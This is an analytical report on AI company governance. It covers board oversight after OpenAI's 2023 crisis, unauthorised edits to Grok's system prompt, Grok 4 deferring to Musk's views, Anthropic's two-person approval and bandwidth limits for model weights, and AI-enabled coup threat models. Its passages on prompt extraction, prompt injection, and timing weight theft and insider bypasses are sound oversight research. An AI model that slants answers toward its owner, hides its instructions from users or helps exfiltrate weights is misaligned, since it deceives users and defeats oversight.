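The fourth layer is the most relevant to what went wrong in 2023. The committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" as well as from the internal and external auditors, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Directors should therefore hear from several groups with first-hand knowledge, one of them outside the company. If the engineers report that a monitor works and the auditor reports that it missed half the attacks in a test, directors will know there is something to investigate even if the chief executive never raises it.

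The four points do not define "independent", specify how often the committee must receive reports or require it to publish anything. The accord also has no common testing method or auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Independence will mean different things at different companies. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors on the committee.

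### Whether the new arrangements would have caught the failures of 2023

The three GPT-4 additions are the easiest case. The internal team would have had a record of only one approval, so its report would have contradicted Altman's statement without Toner asking for the paperwork. An outside auditor could have found the same gap by comparing the new features with the completed reviews.

The test in India would have been a little harder to catch, because Microsoft ran it and OpenAI's internal team might not have been monitoring a partner's systems. But at least one employee knew that the test had skipped its review. A regular reporting line to the committee would have let that employee report this without happening to meet a director in a corridor.

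The false claim about legal clearance that Altman allegedly made would have been harder to detect, because it was made to a colleague and may have left no written record. A rule requiring every exemption from review to be sent to the committee in writing would probably have exposed it. Neither the accord nor the Preparedness Framework clearly sets such a rule. Without one, the internal team would have had to be suspicious enough to check with the lawyers.

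The committee might well have missed the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major" releases, and someone has to decide which releases are major. In November 2022, OpenAI's managers apparently regarded ChatGPT as a modest research preview of an existing model, so they could have left it off the committee's agenda in good faith. Sending directors a list of every planned release, without anyone first judging which ones were important, would have worked better.

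The four layers concern the behaviour of models, so none of them would have revealed who owned the startup fund. For that, directors would have needed ordinary financial controls, such as annual declarations of outside interests that the company's lawyers check against ownership records. The accord also would not have helped with McCauley's allegation that Altman misled another director about her intentions towards Toner, who had written a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's safety policy. Directors can only discover deception of this kind by talking to one another.

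Even where the new arrangements would help, managers still influence what reaches the directors. They hire and promote the internal team, choose the outside evaluator and agree what that evaluator may examine. They can also keep a project so secret that neither the team nor the evaluator knows enough to report on it. Employees may hesitate to use a direct line, since Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him an official warning after he sent directors a memo about security. Directors could reduce these problems by choosing the evaluator themselves, requiring managers to get their approval before dismissing the head of the internal team, and meeting safety staff without managers in the room. Audit committees at large companies already do much of this with their accountants.

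The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding, and its text says only that turning the commitments into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares it with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023. A company that stopped sending reports to its board committee would face no penalty under the accord, and the public might never find out.

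California's SB 53 goes further, requiring OpenAI to pass employees' anonymous safety reports to its directors and to follow its published safety framework, now the *Frontier Governance Framework*. If OpenAI promised in that framework to report every test result and every exemption from review to the board's committee, it could be fined for breaking the promise, and an employee who reported the breach would have some legal protection.

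## Unauthorised changes to Grok's instructions

xAI said that employees changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without approval in February 2025 and again in May. Both changes were gone within days, well before a board committee would have received a report on them. xAI promised new safeguards after the second incident. Their value depends on whether a lone employee can still make such a change, whether anyone would find out, and whether the rules bind Elon Musk, who controls the company.

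### Why one line of text matters so much

When someone asks Grok a question, a program puts the system prompt before the question, adds any posts or web pages that a search has found, and passes all of this to the model, which writes a reply that fits the combined text. Many conversations use the same prompt, so editing one line can alter the next reply to millions of people, and restoring the old line removes the effect just as quickly.

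Changing the model itself takes much longer than editing its prompt. *Make The Prompt Public*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the usual method. A developer writes down the values it wants the model to have, people and AI systems turn that document into thousands of example questions and answers, and training on them often lasts weeks or months. One employee would find it hard to do all this unnoticed, whereas editing a prompt may require only permission to change a file.

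The person making the edit may not know how it will change the model's behaviour. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). An article copied in the AI Incident Database says that subtle wording in ChatGPT's prompt seemed partly responsible when the chatbot began flattering users absurdly in spring 2025. A second person who only reads a new line may therefore miss a problem, so they also need to see how the model answers with the line in place.

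### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February 2025. Within a week, a user asked it who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and told it to print the instructions it was following, eWeek reported. They included an order to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". An X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots, according to VentureBeat, and briefly got Grok to criticise both men anyway.

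Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported his explanation that an employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. Babuschkin did not say when the employee had added it, but Grok 3 was less than a week old, so the line cannot have affected that model's users for more than a week.

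Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that "the system is working as it should", because users could read the prompt. Users did catch the change, but nothing inside xAI had stopped the employee from changing a live product alone, and it isn't clear that anyone there noticed before users did. The openness was also imperfect, because the prompt included a line telling Grok not to display it (The Decoder, 2025). Babuschkin described the line as a precaution against including the prompt in answers by accident.

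### May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. Grok began replying to unrelated posts by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists and courts have widely disputed. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that a baseball podcast got such a reply when it asked for a player's statistics. Users and journalists shared screenshots. xAI did not say when it removed the change, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* put the episode's length at several hours.

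xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it had "circumvented" the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI named nobody and did not explain how they had got round the review. It later blamed the same change for a reply in which Grok cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

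xAI also did not publish the offending text. Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, got Grok to produce what it presented as a verbatim copy, according to Futurism's *Smoking Gun?*. The copy ordered Grok to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". That would explain the replies very well, but a chatbot can invent a plausible prompt as easily as it can repeat a real one. AI Futures Project noted that the command might even have come through a tool connected to Grok, in which case publishing the main prompt would not have exposed it.

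In February the employee apparently changed Grok's instructions without asking anyone, and in May someone bypassed an existing review. A review that one person can skip is enforced only by company policy. Under two-party authorisation, which Anthropic uses for its model weights, the servers would reject any prompt that a second person had not approved.

### What happened to xAI's three promises

xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in replies on X.

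xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), was that an update at about 11 p.m. the night before had changed code "upstream" of the Grok account. The new code added outdated instructions to the ones Grok was meant to follow. Among them were lines telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and should match the tone of the post it was answering. When the post was hateful, Grok's reply often was too.

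xAI did not call this update unauthorised. Either somebody reviewed it and missed the problem, or the stricter review covered the prompt file but not the code that assembles the final text. Both possibilities are bad for the promised safeguard, though the second is easier to fix. xAI has since said that it removed the old code and rebuilt the system. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the review now covers everything that can alter Grok's instructions, or whether one employee could still bypass it.

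A few days before the July failure, xAI openly added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users read the new text and accused xAI of tilting Grok to the right. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on 8 July, according to NPR. Publishing the prompts therefore let people see and object to an approved change, which xAI then partly reversed.

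But the same public record probably led them to the wrong cause. Simon Willison, a programmer who studies system prompts, first guessed that those two instructions had produced the antisemitic replies. When xAI identified the lines it blamed, he found that the one about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. He urged xAI to make its GitHub page update automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate". Automatic publication would prevent forgotten updates, but it would reveal a fault like July's only if it recorded the complete instructions that reached the model, including anything other programs had added.

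A product like Grok also has more than one prompt. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website revealed the instructions for several characters, including one told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. Someone who wanted to slant the answers could edit the prompt that the fewest people read.

xAI kept up publication for about six months. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) still credited it with regularly releasing the full text, and found no such transparency for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. But a September 2026 copy of the company's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, shows that it last updated the collection of Grok prompts on 18 November 2025. It had updated other projects on the page that same month. Unless Grok's prompts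 stayed the same for almost ten months, which seems unlikely, the public versions were out of date. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI developer that published the prompts of its chat products.

The one exception came in July 2026, when the company released the code and main system prompt of Grok Build, its programming agent. The release came after users discovered that Grok Build could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage. It did not cover the chatbot on X.

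xAI does not seem to have announced that it had stopped updating the chatbot's prompts. Something similar happened at Grokipedia, its machine-written encyclopedia, which stopped reviewing edits in April 2026 without telling anyone, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. When a company promises a safeguard voluntarily, outsiders may have to discover for themselves that it has ended.

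xAI's promise of a monitoring team is the hardest to check. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the faulty update, which was live for 16 hours in total, stayed in place until about 3 p.m. Even if staff noticed just before noon, they let Grok keep posting for roughly three more hours. xAI used some of that time to test which instructions were responsible, but it could have switched off the replies first.

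In August 2026, users got Grok to make false accusations against Musk and call for his assassination by putting the words in their profiles and asking it to repeat them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* reports that the posts soon disappeared and some of the accounts were banned. Somebody evidently noticed the posts, but it may have been X's ordinary moderators rather than xAI's monitors. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least four full-time employees. HuffPost Greece's *Η xAI εκπαίδευσε το Grok του Μασκ με υλικό σεξουαλικής βίας*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that xAI had only a handful of people on its safety team for part of 2025. The monitors could have belonged to another team, and xAI does not appear to have said how many it has.

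### Whether anyone can refuse the owner

If Musk asked an engineer to make Grok speak more favourably of one of his companies, and a second engineer approved the new line, the review would have worked as designed, even though both engineers work for him. After the May incident, a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether Musk was the rogue employee, and it answered that the boss "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". That reasoning is sound, although a chatbot's guess is not evidence of what happened.

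There is no public evidence that Musk ordered either change. People suspected him because he had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but an employee who shared his views or hoped to please him could have acted without being asked. The employee behind the February change reportedly thought it would help. A strict review could stop employees from making such misguided changes on their own, even if it could not restrain Musk.

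Former staff have described a company where refusing Musk would be difficult. *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary published by Liberal.gr in February 2026, reports that one told The Verge Musk was actively trying to make Grok "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. Another called safety a dead department. Both spoke anonymously, and neither account specifically concerns the review of prompts.

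Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns about Grok (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Kim says he worked on reassessing Grok's political bias after the July failure (Сизов, 2026, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*). His claims are still allegations. He left in September 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect. That law would probably not protect someone who reported only a politically slanted prompt, because the slant falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

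Publishing the prompt constrains Musk, as the owner, only indirectly. If the published prompt is complete and up to date, users can see a line he ordered and criticise him for it, but they can't make him remove it. According to The Decoder, xAI's revised prompts after the July failure still told Grok to assume the media is biased. Musk would be bound only if someone he could not overrule or dismiss had the power to block a change.

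An owner could also publish one prompt and use another. AI Futures Project argues that ordinary law would discourage this, since companies can face fraud charges for lying and an employee could expose the secret version. That is a reasonable answer to deliberate lying, especially with strong whistleblower protection, but a weaker one to what has happened at xAI, where one publication was incomplete and later ones stopped. A company can blame either on carelessness. An outside auditor with access to the servers could compare the instructions Grok receives with the published ones without having to prove anyone's intentions.

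### Changes that no prompt can show

A complete record of Grok's prompts would still not show what xAI had changed in training. In July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI attributed this to the model's reasoning rather than to an instruction. It said that when asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. To correct this, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and published the line (Willison, 2025). Reading the earlier prompt would not have revealed the behaviour. Users noticed it because Grok's searches were visible, and a preference that required no search would have been much harder to spot.

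Training also affects how a model responds to its prompt. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that changing the prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism in the same way, so xAI must have taken a looser approach to safety. He may have overstated how robust the other models were, but two models can respond very differently to the same instructions.

AI Futures Project accepts that anyone with a patient plan to manipulate public opinion could put the bias into training instead of the prompt. Someone might even train a model to secretly serve one person. The group therefore wants developers to publish the document that describes the values they train for, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do. People could then see which values a company claims to train for, but not which examples it used. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI no points on disclosure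 of the main sources of user data in its training.

Outsiders can still look for the results by putting the same thousand questions about Musk, his companies and his rivals to each new version of Grok and comparing the answers. If the answers shifted while the system prompt stayed the same, training would be a likely cause. xAI would only need to provide an accurate copy of the system prompt. However, the test could easily miss a bias that appeared only for certain users or on subjects nobody had thought to test.

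## Anthropic's two-person approval for access to model weights

In May 2025, someone at xAI bypassed a review and changed Grok's instructions. The same month, Anthropic announced that software would prevent any employee from accessing its model weights without a second person's approval. This rule was one of more than 100 new security controls that accompanied the release of its Claude Opus 4 model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main ones.

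The controls are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections Anthropic had promised to have in place for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out. Some ASL-3 protections are meant to stop users from getting such help from the released model. The others protect the weights, because a thief who had them could run the model on other computers without Anthropic's filters or monitoring.

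### One request for access

Suppose an engineer needs to find out why a damaged weights file won't load. Anthropic's documents describe these steps:

1. She requests access and proves who she is with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough.
2. She gives a reason for the request.
3. A second employee approves or refuses it at the time she makes it.
4. If the colleague approves, the system lets her in for a limited period. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps in a log of changes to its safety policy, were to grant only the smallest set of permissions necessary.
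5. Her access ends automatically when the time runs out.

The last step matters because people forget to withdraw permissions, as may have happened with Jasmine Wang's access to an executive's mailbox at OpenAI.

Anthropic collects security events in a central log, which software searches for suspicious activity. Two-party approval makes the search easier, because every legitimate use of the weights should have a matching request and a stated reason. Access without approval would be immediately suspicious, unlike access to Meta's open databases.

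Anthropic has not published what each log entry records, how long access lasts or whether the engineer's own manager may approve her request. For public safety reasons, it also redacted some material about two-party approval from its February 2026 risk report. An attacker could use some of these details, but without them outsiders can't tell how independent the second person is.

Anthropic says in the same report that only devices it manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing weights. Holders of privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks even if the login details are valid. A thief who had taken the engineer's password would therefore still need her key, an approved device, a connection from an approved network and a colleague's consent.

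The colleague approves her entry to the system but not each action she takes there, so she could start copying the file instead of repairing it. A stricter rule would have a second person read every command before it ran, which would make ordinary research very slow. In 2024, Anthropic planned a less disruptive approach, giving researchers tools that let them do most of their work without directly accessing the weights.

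### Approved code and approved programs

Someone could try to avoid the request by changing the code that requires it, so Anthropic requires additional reviews of some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. It assigns the critical parts of these repositories to particular teams and makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically, so that an attacker can't easily pass off a change as a colleague's. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but a human reviewer who relies on Claude may miss the same problems it does.

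Anthropic uses "binary allowlisting" on employees' computers, which allows only programs the company has approved to run. If an engineer opens an email attachment that contains a malicious program, the program should not start, even if nobody has seen it before. Traditional antivirus software blocks programs that it recognises as harmful, so it can miss new ones. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting and its device-monitoring software would block less sophisticated malware. A more skilled attacker might look for a flaw in a program that Anthropic had approved.

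The 2024 plans also included fake model weights as bait. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so an alarm on them should almost never go off by mistake.

### How a limit on outgoing data slows a thief

Anthropic considered its "egress bandwidth controls" the most unusual of the new measures. They limit how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are stored. Most company secrets are small enough to send in seconds, but a large model's weights take much longer to transfer, so limiting the speed makes them harder to steal.

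In 2026 Anthropic described its weights as "multi-terabyte". A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, and the time a thief would need to send it out is that number divided by the speed of the connection.

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days |

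These speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic has not published its limits. At the fastest speed, the theft could be over before anyone had read the first alert. At the slowest, security staff would have more than two weeks to notice an unusual flow of data and block it. The limit only slows a theft, so it does little good unless someone is monitoring data transfers.

A thief could shorten the transfer by storing each of the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16. This would cut the file to a quarter of its size and the slowest transfer to under five days, though it would probably make the model somewhat worse. If the company had ten exits and capped each at 10 megabits per second, the thief could use all of them at once and copy the full file in less than two days. The company therefore has to limit the total rate across all exits as well.

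The harder problem is that a commercial model has to send answers to its customers. Suppose each conversation produces 400 bytes of text a second, which is faster than most people read. A limit of 10 megabits per second would support about 3,000 conversations at once. A million conversations would need 3.2 gigabits per second, and at that speed someone could send out the whole file in 83 minutes. A company with that many customers would have to set limits for separate groups of machines and check where the data was going.

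Anthropic called its first version preliminary. It said that to do the work, it had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, as OpenAI reportedly does with its most sensitive technology. Neither arrangement would do much to protect small secrets. An hour of recorded conversation might take up 30 megabytes, which would leave in 24 seconds even at the slowest speed in the table.

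### Which attackers the standard covered

The ASL-3 security standard was meant to make Anthropic "highly protected" against most attackers who might try to steal weights. These included politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, and states using broad methods that did not single Anthropic out.

The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company and roughly ten other groups that Anthropic thought had comparable resources or backing. It covered "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have permanent access to those systems or can request temporary access. It also excluded any insider whom a state had recruited or coerced.

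These names are misleading because the definitions depend on access, not skill. A skilled hacker in the sales department would be a basic insider, while the engineer with the damaged file is a sophisticated one because she can make the request. The standard therefore excluded the people who use the two-party system. The system should still make theft harder for them, but Anthropic did not claim it would stop them.

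Anthropic widened the exclusion in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. The previous version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In its log, Anthropic calls the change a minor revision to a footnote.

An AI safety researcher outside the company objected publicly the day after the release. Anthropic had not said how many employees could access systems that process weights, and the researcher thought it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could keep out organised criminals if it could not stop its own employees, since criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Staff would also lose a simple way to check the company's security promise, which was to ask how easily they could steal the weights themselves.

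Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its policy. On weapons, it argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model. It considered this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft by one of the relatively few employees able to steal the weights. At the ASL-3 threshold for automating AI research, it mainly worried that AI systems would sabotage its work from within, which does not require anyone to steal weights.

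The argument about weapons is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief could publish the weights. Anthropic can block a jailbreak after learning about it, but it could never recall a published model. The researcher also pointed out that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. His point about hacked accounts applies less to Anthropic than to most companies, because a criminal with control of one engineer's account would still need a second person to approve the request.

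The timing made him suspect that Anthropic had not met the old standard when it decided that the new model needed ASL-3. He accepted that there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Nothing Anthropic has published shows whether it had met the standard. He also thought that most other AI companies had made weaker promises about security.

### The chance of having two hostile people

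Suppose 50 people can request access to the weights, and each has an illustrative 1 per cent chance of being hostile or of having lost control of their account to someone who is. Suppose also that these chances are independent.

The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one bad insider is 39.5 per cent. The chance of exactly one is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 30.6 per cent, which leaves 8.9 per cent for two or more. The company's relevant risk is 39.5 per cent if any one of the 50 can copy the weights alone, and 8.9 per cent if it takes two.

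With 10 authorised people, the chance of at least one bad insider is 9.6 per cent and of at least two 0.4 per cent. Cutting the list from 50 to 10 reduces the first risk to about a quarter of its previous level and the second to about a twentieth. But a short list may leave nobody available to approve an urgent repair at night.

The 8.9 per cent assumes that two hostile people find each other and that one can choose the other as approver. If the system picked an approver at random, a hostile engineer would have only a 1 per cent chance of getting a hostile colleague. If every hostile person among the 50 tried once, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about 0.5 per cent. But a randomly chosen colleague might not understand the request well enough to judge it.

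All of these figures assume that an honest approver refuses a bad request, but approvers who see the same routine request every day may stop reading the reasons. If they approve 90 per cent of requests without checking, and each hostile person among the 50 tries once, the chance that at least one gets in is about 36 per cent, which is hardly better than having no second person. A company could test how carefully its approvers read by occasionally sending them requests with poor justifications.

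Independence also fails if both people answer to the same manager. Suppose the manager of the group of 10 also has a 1 per cent chance of being hostile and can get any two of them to cooperate. The chance that someone can get round the rule rises from 0.4 per cent to about 1.4 per cent, and the manager accounts for most of that. A prompt review at xAI in which both engineers work for Elon Musk has the same weakness. An approver from a separate team would help, provided the manager had no say over that person's pay or promotion. A flaw in one approved program can also undermine independence if it lets an attacker take over both employees' laptops.

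In 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that it still had "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls and was trying to reduce them. Anyone covered by an exception to two-party approval could act alone. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Claude through their cloud services, so some people who could threaten the weights may work for other companies. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and a system for approving access.

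### RAND's five levels and the European code

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights uses much the same five levels as RAND's later study of know-how. The table's last column is an approximate comparison, because Anthropic did not define ASL-3 in RAND's terms.

| RAND level | Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Yes |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Yes |
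| 3 | A criminal gang with ten experts, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Gangs, but not insiders who can get access to the weights |
| 4 | A leading state agency's ordinary operation, with about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million | No, if the state targets Anthropic |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | No |

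ASL-3 falls somewhat short of RAND's level 3, despite the matching numbers. RAND recommended that developers keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, reduce the number of people with access to the weights and set up programmes against insider threats. Anthropic was doing all of this to some extent. For the highest levels, RAND also recommended physically limiting the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, so that a thief who took over the software could not remove the limits. Anthropic's early bandwidth limits were a step in that direction.

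The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also deals with insiders. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to state which attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders. It requires them to run background checks on employees and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights, and to train staff to recognise and report insider threats. It also treats a model as a possible insider that might copy or sabotage itself, so developers have to run models in closed environments.

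The code focuses more on whom a company trusts than on what a trusted person can do alone. A background check may reveal debts or a false employment history, but it won't predict that an engineer will become angry with her employer two years later, when two-party approval would still apply to her. The two measures work well together because vetting reduces the 1 per cent in the calculation and a second approver reduces the harm any one person can do.

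### What Anthropic promises in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said that the ASL-3 standard had proved feasible and that it had been improving the safeguards since activating them. Its risk report from the same month still excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from the scope of its protections. In 2025 Anthropic had argued that its models did not warrant protection against such insiders, but it now said that defending against these attackers would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The new explanation is more candid, and it is also more worrying if Anthropic's models have become more valuable to steal.

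Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also lists this among the commitments that don't depend on other companies.

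The recommendations go much further. Anthropic thinks developers will probably need security roughly in line with RAND's level 4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons. It recommends the same for models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research. By then, it says, developers should also be able to show that malicious insiders with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. This would require restrictions or monitoring for everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO".

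Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to follow the recommendations if it has a clear lead in building such a model, and to delay its work if necessary for as long as the lead lasts. It also promises to at least match its competitors if they can all show that they have contained the risk.

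Anthropic's own plan for automated research relies more on monitoring. The company wants to have "eyes on everything", keeping central logs of all critical work on AI development and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. This could catch an engineer who copied weights after a colleague had approved her request. But the logs would also record much of what safety staff do and would need strict access rules, as Meta found with its recordings. The policy does not specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive.

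The July version also limits who at Anthropic can read its full risk reports. Anthropic previously promised to share them with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. This is milder than OpenAI's tenting and still leaves many people who could object, but fewer employees can now check whether a redaction hides something important.

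### What an intruder can learn without the weights

People can gain unauthorized use of a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that would normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody had taken any weights, so the two-party approval requirement didn't apply.

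Cathedral Systems, the start-up that later agreed to test OpenAI's defences, showed that an intruder could get at Anthropic's information without attacking the weights. In early October 2026, it told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Its researchers had first spent several days trying to get in through Anthropic's own software. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that they then used AI agents to attack the business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and that the agents found a way in within 12 hours.

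Cathedral said its agents had reached Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models, meeting transcripts, salary details and job offers, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not confirm the categories of information Cathedral listed.

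Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion looks. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and has contracts with three federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, and he thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

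Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day. It found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws, and reconnected the affected services only after the suppliers confirmed they had fixed them. This suggests its monitoring worked reasonably well, although Anthropic did not say how much the agents had read by then.

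If Cathedral's description of the Slack messages is accurate, the intrusion exposed a kind of secret that ASL-3 was not designed to protect. Requiring a second person to approve every conversation would be impractical, but Anthropic could keep its most sensitive discussions in channels that no outside business software can access. Its 2024 plans also included regular sweeps of its offices for hidden surveillance devices, which might have found a recorder like the one in OpenAI's conference room.

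## Proposals to stop a few insiders controlling powerful AI

Anthropic thinks AI developers may eventually need restrictions that apply even to their chief executives, but it has not promised to adopt them regardless of what its competitors do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case for such restrictions. The paper argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Those responsible could be an AI company's leaders, a head of state or military officials. Nobody has done this, and the argument concerns AI that could do most of the work of a company, a ministry or an army.

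### Why a coup might need fewer people

Coups have usually needed many people, including soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out the new leaders' orders. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over more of this work, and they warn that whoever controls the AI could train it to obey them alone. Stix and colleagues similarly say that companies could train their AI workers not to strike.

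Employees of AI developers can still refuse to cooperate. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned, and the threat worked because the company could hardly have run without them. Staff could also use such a threat against a chief executive. In 2018, protests by Google employees helped end the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage.

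This premise would be false if AI could not do enough of the work. For example, a company might automate all its programming and still depend on people to guard and repair its data centres. But AI would only have to replace the people whose refusal would stop the plan. The premise would also be false if the AI systems refused illegal orders, which is why Davidson and colleagues want developers to train them to follow the law.

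The argument also assumes that a few leaders could have exclusive access to a model much better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion or military planning. Stix and colleagues say a company might open a new model to all staff, to selected teams or only to its leaders. In the most restrictive case, only the chief executive could use it.

A company could increase its lead by having AI do its research. Stix and colleagues suppose that better algorithms normally triple what a given amount of computing power can achieve each year, and that using AI to do the research raises this to nine times. The company would then make a year's normal progress in six months, since the square root of 9 is 3. Secrecy would also matter more. Under the same assumptions, someone who knows only the company's algorithms from nine months ago is behind by a factor of 3^0.75, or about 2.3, at the normal rate and 9^0.75,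 or about 5.2, at the faster rate. Outsiders might not notice the change, because better software doesn't require the new chips and data centres that usually reveal a company's plans.

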